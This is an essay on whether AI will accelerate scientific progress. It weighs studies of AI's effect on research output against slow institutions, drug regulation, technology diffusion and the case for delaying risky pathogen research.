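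After adopting AI, researchers cited work that was about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited than before. When Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing search in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing also began opening newer and less-cited papers, compared with people who came through Google. These effects are small, but they run against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would send even more readers to famous papers. They suggest that AI can spread readers' attention more widely as well as take up more of it.

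Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise in output. The software has more chances to flag researchers who are about to finish several papers, so some of those it flags may have been entering a productive period anyway.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied AI as a research method instead of a writing aid. They searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, leaving out mathematics and computer science, and identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and first led a project 1.37 years sooner.

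To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how much of that space random batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular subjects without building on each other's results.

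The 4.63% is a gap between two groups of papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers were fewer than one in 100 of the total. Papers that use telescopes or gene sequencers would probably also cover less ground than the rest of science, because any tool suits some questions better than others. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to AI being most useful where data are plentiful. The narrowing would become a problem if scientists dropped questions that lack data in order to use AI, since those questions include many about how things began. The career gains give scientists a reason to do this, but the study can't show how many have, or whether AI caused the gains.

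Both studies mostly describe AI tools older than those of 2026. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end before AI could reason at length about a problem. Much of the AI in Hao and colleagues' sample consists of pattern-finding methods that were common long before ChatGPT.

### What the proofs of 2026 change

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it discussed AI similar to the language models of July 2025, while AI companies' predictions were about far more capable systems. The objection looks stronger now that AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, as it did in 2026, which is clearly progress.

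But most of the difficulties in the argument don't apply to famous theorems. Every number theorist had heard of the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof could not get lost among thousands of minor papers. Lean checked the proof, so nobody had to trust the author's software. And mathematicians already agreed that the question was worth answering. The results are weaker evidence on whether AI can find good new questions, or whether anyone would notice the answers.

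The concern about understanding applies even to these successes. Narayanan and Kapoor treat pure mathematics as the extreme case, because understanding is its main purpose. Students left foliations after Thurston had proved the main theorems, and many young mathematicians now say they are less likely to stay in the profession. But within days of the original refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, people posted simpler ones, some of which may teach more. AI can now help make results easier to understand, work that had to wait for other people in Thurston's field.

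Outside mathematics, much depends on how soon someone can tell a good result from a bad one. A blog post about Chu and Evans's study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), makes an exception for advances that a small laboratory can test for itself. Its examples, CRISPR gene editing and deep learning, spread quickly through very large fields. Hurricane forecasters can also test a new model quickly, and they can use an accurate forecast without fully understanding it.

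The argument is strongest in fields such as nutrition. One person with AI and a public health dataset can produce dozens of papers linking foods to diseases. No quick test shows which links are real, and a proper trial could take years. Each paper takes reviewers' time and makes the sound ones harder to find. The abundant public data also attracts people who want to publish a lot. More research in these fields could plausibly leave doctors less sure what to believe, though nobody has yet measured whether it has.

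Narayanan and Kapoor see one hopeful possibility, that universities will have to stop counting papers because they have become so easy to produce. They suggest giving career credit only for work that is hard to automate, such as new theories. As AI improved, hiring committees would have to keep revising which work qualifies, but they change their criteria slowly. Chu and Evans propose that the most prestigious universities reward fewer, deeper papers. A committee could do that by reading three papers from each candidate and ignoring the rest, however capable AI becomes.

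## Would research go round slow institutions, and should it?

A company that discovers something with AI can often use it without a journal, a public grant or its own government's approval. So how much slow institutions hold back progress depends partly on how much research can proceed without them. Some people expect enormous gains despite the delays, while others expect institutions to determine how fast progress happens. Still others worry that discoveries will arrive before anyone is ready for them.

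### Slower gains, but still enormous ones

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five limits on what it could do. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some questions need data that nobody has, so particle physicists would still be short of accelerator results however clever they became. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and nobody can break the laws of physics. The fifth limit is "constraints from humans", meaning laws, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks regulation and misplaced fears greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, although all three worked.

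Even so, he expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of such AI arriving. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that together these drive more than half of its progress. Many of them could have come sooner. Biologists knew about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once, and he guesses that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

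Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large trial to find out whether it is worth taking. Testing a more effective drug takes far fewer patients. The trial of the hypothetical pandemic drug that prevented a quarter of deaths needed 906 people in each group, but a trial of one that prevented three-quarters would need only 76. Hospitals could test ten of the stronger drugs with fewer patients than they would need to test the weaker one.

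But doctors would learn less about safety from the smaller trials. If none of the 76 people on a drug had a stroke, the true risk could still be as high as 4%, whereas it would probably be below about 0.3% if none of 906 people did.

Amodei also assumes that testing and approving each drug will take only about a year. Trials and review now take ten and a half years on average. At that pace, a drug that entered trials on the day such AI arrived would reach patients only after the decade he forecasts had ended. Biologists might gain a century of knowledge in that decade, but patients would have few of the resulting treatments. He expects such obstacles to weaken as AI finds ways round them. It could design laboratory models that replace some animal tests, improve the trial system, or help to create "new jurisdictions where clinical trials have less bureaucracy".

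Amodei thinks regulators should have approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about two months rather than nine. Pfizer's main trial alone took longer than two months to give a clear answer, so regulators would have had to act before the answer came or get it another way, such as by deliberately infecting volunteers. But he also says, in a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb "without extreme turbulence".

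### Adoption at the speed of people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that more papers mean more progress, also doubt that AI will transform society within a few years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but products and working habits improve through trial and error with real users, so they expect the large effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant, and their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that it doesn't mean "mundane or predictable" either.

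Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a chess program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero took a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving the software, but they needed more than two decades because they could not let unsafe software practise on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, from drug testing to economic policy. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow such experiments to multiply as fast as AI could design them.

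The proofs of 2026 don't test this view, because a theorem is true whether or not anyone adopts it. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework still holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that keeps building better AI. He made the case again in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since a technology could spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. For research institutions, though, how fast AI spreads matters more than whether it counts as normal, and Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, defends only the claim about speed. He finds that people are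 taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

### What happened with electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. The economist Paul David showed in 1990 that electricity had little visible effect on American productivity for nearly 40 years afterwards. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains what factory owners did during those years.

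In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first many owners bought electric motors but kept the shafts, with each motor driving a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the rest. In the three decades before 1919, American manufacturers' output from a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year, or at most 35% in total. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by 76%.

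Much of the wait made financial sense. Replacing a steam-powered factory that still worked was often unprofitable, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because power companies escaped the control of town governments and built regional networks under state regulators. Going round slow institutions helped in that case, but the companies were still regulated, by fewer and larger bodies than before.

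*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that productivity and output rose in factories that adopted electricity, compared with those that didn't. It attributes delays in adoption partly to the need for better power transmission and finance. This makes electricity a less discouraging example, because building power lines can end that kind of delay, whereas a delay caused by habit may last until a new generation of managers takes over.

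### First use and heavy use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The last three figures in the table come from the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* by WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property.

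| What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|
| First power station to half of US factory power | 37 years |
| Invention to first use in a country, 15 technologies | 45 years on average |
| The same, 31 technologies | 41 years on average |
| The same, technologies from before 1950 | 50 years |
| The same, technologies from after 2000 | 15 years |
| Release of ChatGPT to users in almost every country | Days |
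| Genetically modified crops, discovery to approval | 16.5 years on average |
| Solar panels, to 1% of the market | More than 50 years |

ChatGPT's rapid spread shows how many people have tried AI but not how heavily they use it, so it doesn't settle whether adoption is slow. Electricity raised productivity only once factories used it heavily. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, according to the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, while only 20% had adopted personal computers three years after they went on sale. Yet people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Even if it made those hours a quarter more productive, overall productivity would rise by less than 1%. These figures are more than two years old, and AI can now do far more, so they are a poor guide to how heavily people use it today.

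An institution can also use AI heavily without cutting staff. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect.

WIPO attributes ChatGPT's rapid adoption to the internet, which was already in place. Solar panels and genetically modified crops needed factories, land or approval. AI used for research can follow either pattern. A mathematician can start using a new model the day it is released, but an AI-designed drug has to go through the same hospitals and regulators as any other.

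### A century of decisions in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are less worried about delayed benefits. They think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. They estimate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or 10,000-fold after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They expect AI research effort to grow even more, by at least ten million-fold.

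In Jones's model, more thinking can't speed up research much when other steps stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so slow medical trials don't hold back mathematics or computer science. That is a fair answer about overall progress, but it implies that progress would be uneven, and the average could be very high while patients noticed little change.

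To show what a century of change in one decade would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. In this version, astronauts land on the Moon in 1929, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a course "filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest imagining that technology advances at its normal speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

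They are concerned about decisions that people can't easily reverse, such as who commands an automated army, what rights AI systems should have, who owns resources in space, and how to prevent the use of new biological weapons. They don't claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress.

Slow adoption offers less protection here than Narayanan and Kapoor's examples might suggest. The figures in the table measure how long a technology takes to reach a country or a large share of its potential users. A new drug does little good until thousands of doctors prescribe it, but a new weapon could do enormous harm even if only one group had it.

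### Why not leave it to later AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think more capable AI may solve some of these problems, even though AI creates them. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that a machine will soon find in an afternoon. But they give several reasons not to rely on this for everything.

Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. That group would then control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

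Other solutions are available only early on. New treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and excellent advice wouldn't necessarily shorten that by much. Their terms can also last a long time. The last major international agreement on space has lasted almost 60 years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits of advanced AI to a one-in-five chance of getting everything, but once one is clearly ahead, it has no reason to share.

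People may also fail to use good advice. Politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty, and in early 2025 American and British officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models. Getting ministers to listen to advice is harder than giving officials access to these models, which governments can do quite quickly, as the FDA did for its drug reviewers that June.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss ways to slow the acceleration. A country with a comfortable lead in AI could pause, and governments could require safety tests before a model's release. They also suggest starting the acceleration earlier, so that it stretches over more years and its fastest period is less extreme. That would be risky, because an earlier start would certainly leave less time to prepare and might not produce the gentler peak they predict.

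### Companies with their own money

AI companies paid for the mathematical results of 2026 themselves, so they needed no grants. They hardly needed journals either, since anyone could check the proofs that came with Lean code.

In other fields, a company can announce a result without giving outsiders the means to test it. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a newer version of its protein program, in *Nature* but withheld the code. Researchers could run only a limited number of predictions a day on the company's website. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and the company released the code for academic use six months after publication.

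Theranos, an American blood-testing company, went much further. It published hardly any data and relied, for most of its tests, on the FDA's practice of not reviewing tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. Investors gave it more than $700 million, and patients had their blood taken in ordinary pharmacies. In 2015 a newspaper reported that the technology did not work as the company claimed. The next year Theranos threw out two years of results from its own machines. Avoiding outside checks had let it reach patients quickly, but some of them made medical decisions based on faulty results.

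No such gap exists for new drugs. A company can design a molecule as fast as its computers allow, but it can't normally sell the drug without a regulator's approval, and most patients can't afford it unless an insurer or health service pays.

Skipping safety precautions can also slow a company down. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution and has done well in the market. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think caution helped Waymo succeed, which is plausible, though four companies are too few to prove it.

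### Results without a journal

Researchers can build on a result from a preprint, but insurers usually want more. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, can pay for a cancer drug even when the FDA hasn't approved it for the patient's type of cancer. It does so if certain reference guides support the use, or if it accepts evidence from papers in about two dozen named journals. A preprint doesn't count, so a patient may have to wait for peer review after her doctor has read the result.

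Health services can act on research sooner when they trust the people who did it. The NHS, for example, acted on RECOVERY's dexamethasone result the day it was announced. Health services would be unlikely to act that quickly on an equally good result from an unknown team.

Preprint servers can also become slow institutions. Anyone who posts to arXiv to avoid a journal's queue is now limited to two submissions a month.

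### Countries with fewer rules

A company can also take its work abroad. WIPO reports that genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of American cotton fields but only five years in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process. South Africa also grows much less cotton, so fewer farmers had to change. Still, the comparison suggests that approval rules can speed or delay the spread of a useful technology by years.

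A permissive country's approval is harder to export. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine against COVID-19 in August 2020, after testing it on 76 people and before any large trial. Results published in *The Lancet* the following February put its effectiveness at 91.6%, so the vaccine itself seems to have worked. But the European Medicines Agency never authorised it, and the United States did not accept Sputnik V when reopening its borders to vaccinated travellers that November. Many Russians didn't trust the vaccine either. Fewer than one in five had had a first dose by the start of July 2021, although it had been free to all adults since January.

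Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, resembles the new jurisdictions Amodei has in mind. Investors founded it under a law that let special zones write many of their own rules, and an American company offered a gene therapy there for about $25,000. American insurers don't normally cover treatments that the FDA hasn't approved, so patients had to pay for it themselves. Honduras's Congress repealed the law in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company was attracted by the speed Próspera offered, but that speed depended on a legal status that Honduras could withdraw.

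Early treatment abroad could still help patients elsewhere if the clinics followed everyone they treated and published the results, because regulators at home could use that evidence. A clinic that charges for an unproven treatment has little reason to look for failures, so the country that allows the treatment would have to require follow-up and publication.

### Waiting for evidence and waiting in a queue

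Most of these routes let a company avoid delay, but some delays protect people. Epic, an American medical software company, sold hospitals a program that was supposed to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. An independent trial in a few hospitals would probably have revealed the problem before other hospitals bought the program.

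People also die because of delay. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. A drug that prevented one in a hundred of those deaths would save 6,000 lives a year, so 5,000 more people would die during a ten-month review. Those patients are hard to identify, while the victims of a bad drug are widely publicized, so officials have more reason to fear approving a drug too early than too late.

But some delays protect patients more than others. If companies could sell every drug as soon as it entered phase 1, more than eleven drugs that now fail would be on sale for every one that now reaches the market. It takes years of trials to tell them apart. A month in which an application sits unopened protects patients only if evidence is arriving from elsewhere, as it was with thalidomide. A regulator that wants to speed up safely should therefore start by cutting its queues, and shorten trials only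 where fewer patients or less time would give nearly as good an answer.

### A cancer drug and a dangerous pathogen

The case for delay is much stronger when a mistake can spread. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The teams wanted to learn which mutations public health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the new viruses might escape, or that somebody might use the papers to make them.

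A US advisory board first recommended leaving out key details, then changed its mind, and journals published both papers in full in 2012. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The US government stopped funding new work of this kind in 2014 and resumed in December 2017 with a new system of review. The scientists agreed on a pause about a month after the controversy began, while the government took six years to settle on its rules.

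A rough calculation shows why the balance differs. Suppose a cancer drug has a 90% chance of saving 6,000 lives a year, and a 10% chance of a hidden danger that would kill 1,000 people before doctors noticed. On average, an extra year of testing would mean 5,400 more deaths from cancer and prevent at most 100 deaths from the hidden danger.

Now suppose an experiment on a flu virus has the same chance of leading to a vaccine that saves as many lives, but also has one chance in 5,000 of starting a pandemic that kills 50 million people, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu. The average loss is 10,000 lives, so taking a year for precautions that removed the risk would save more lives than it lost. If the chance were one in 50,000, the average loss would be 1,000 lives, and the delay would lose more than it saved. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real chance of a pandemic to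 within a factor of ten, so experts who agree about everything else can disagree about whether to wait.

Averages also leave out important differences between risks. Cancer patients can weigh the risks of a new drug and refuse it, while people who catch an escaped virus have no say in whether to take that risk. A regulator can take a drug off the market, but nobody can recall a virus, or the instructions for making one, once they are out.

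Avoiding the rules is also more dangerous with pathogens. The American review system of 2017 covered only research funded by the US health department. By then a team in Canada, with money from a small drug company, had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order pieces of DNA at a cost of about $100,000. The team hoped to make a better vaccine, and horsepox is not thought to be a serious danger to people, but the same methods could help somebody recreate smallpox.

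A country that approves a cancer drug early mainly puts its own patients at risk, and other countries can learn from the results, but a country that allows careless work on a flu virus puts everyone at risk. A pause on such virus work protects people only if nearly every laboratory that could do it joins in. The 2012 pause took 39 signatures, and if AI lets many more people do these experiments, the next one will need far more, including some from people who don't belong to any scientific community that could ask them to stop.
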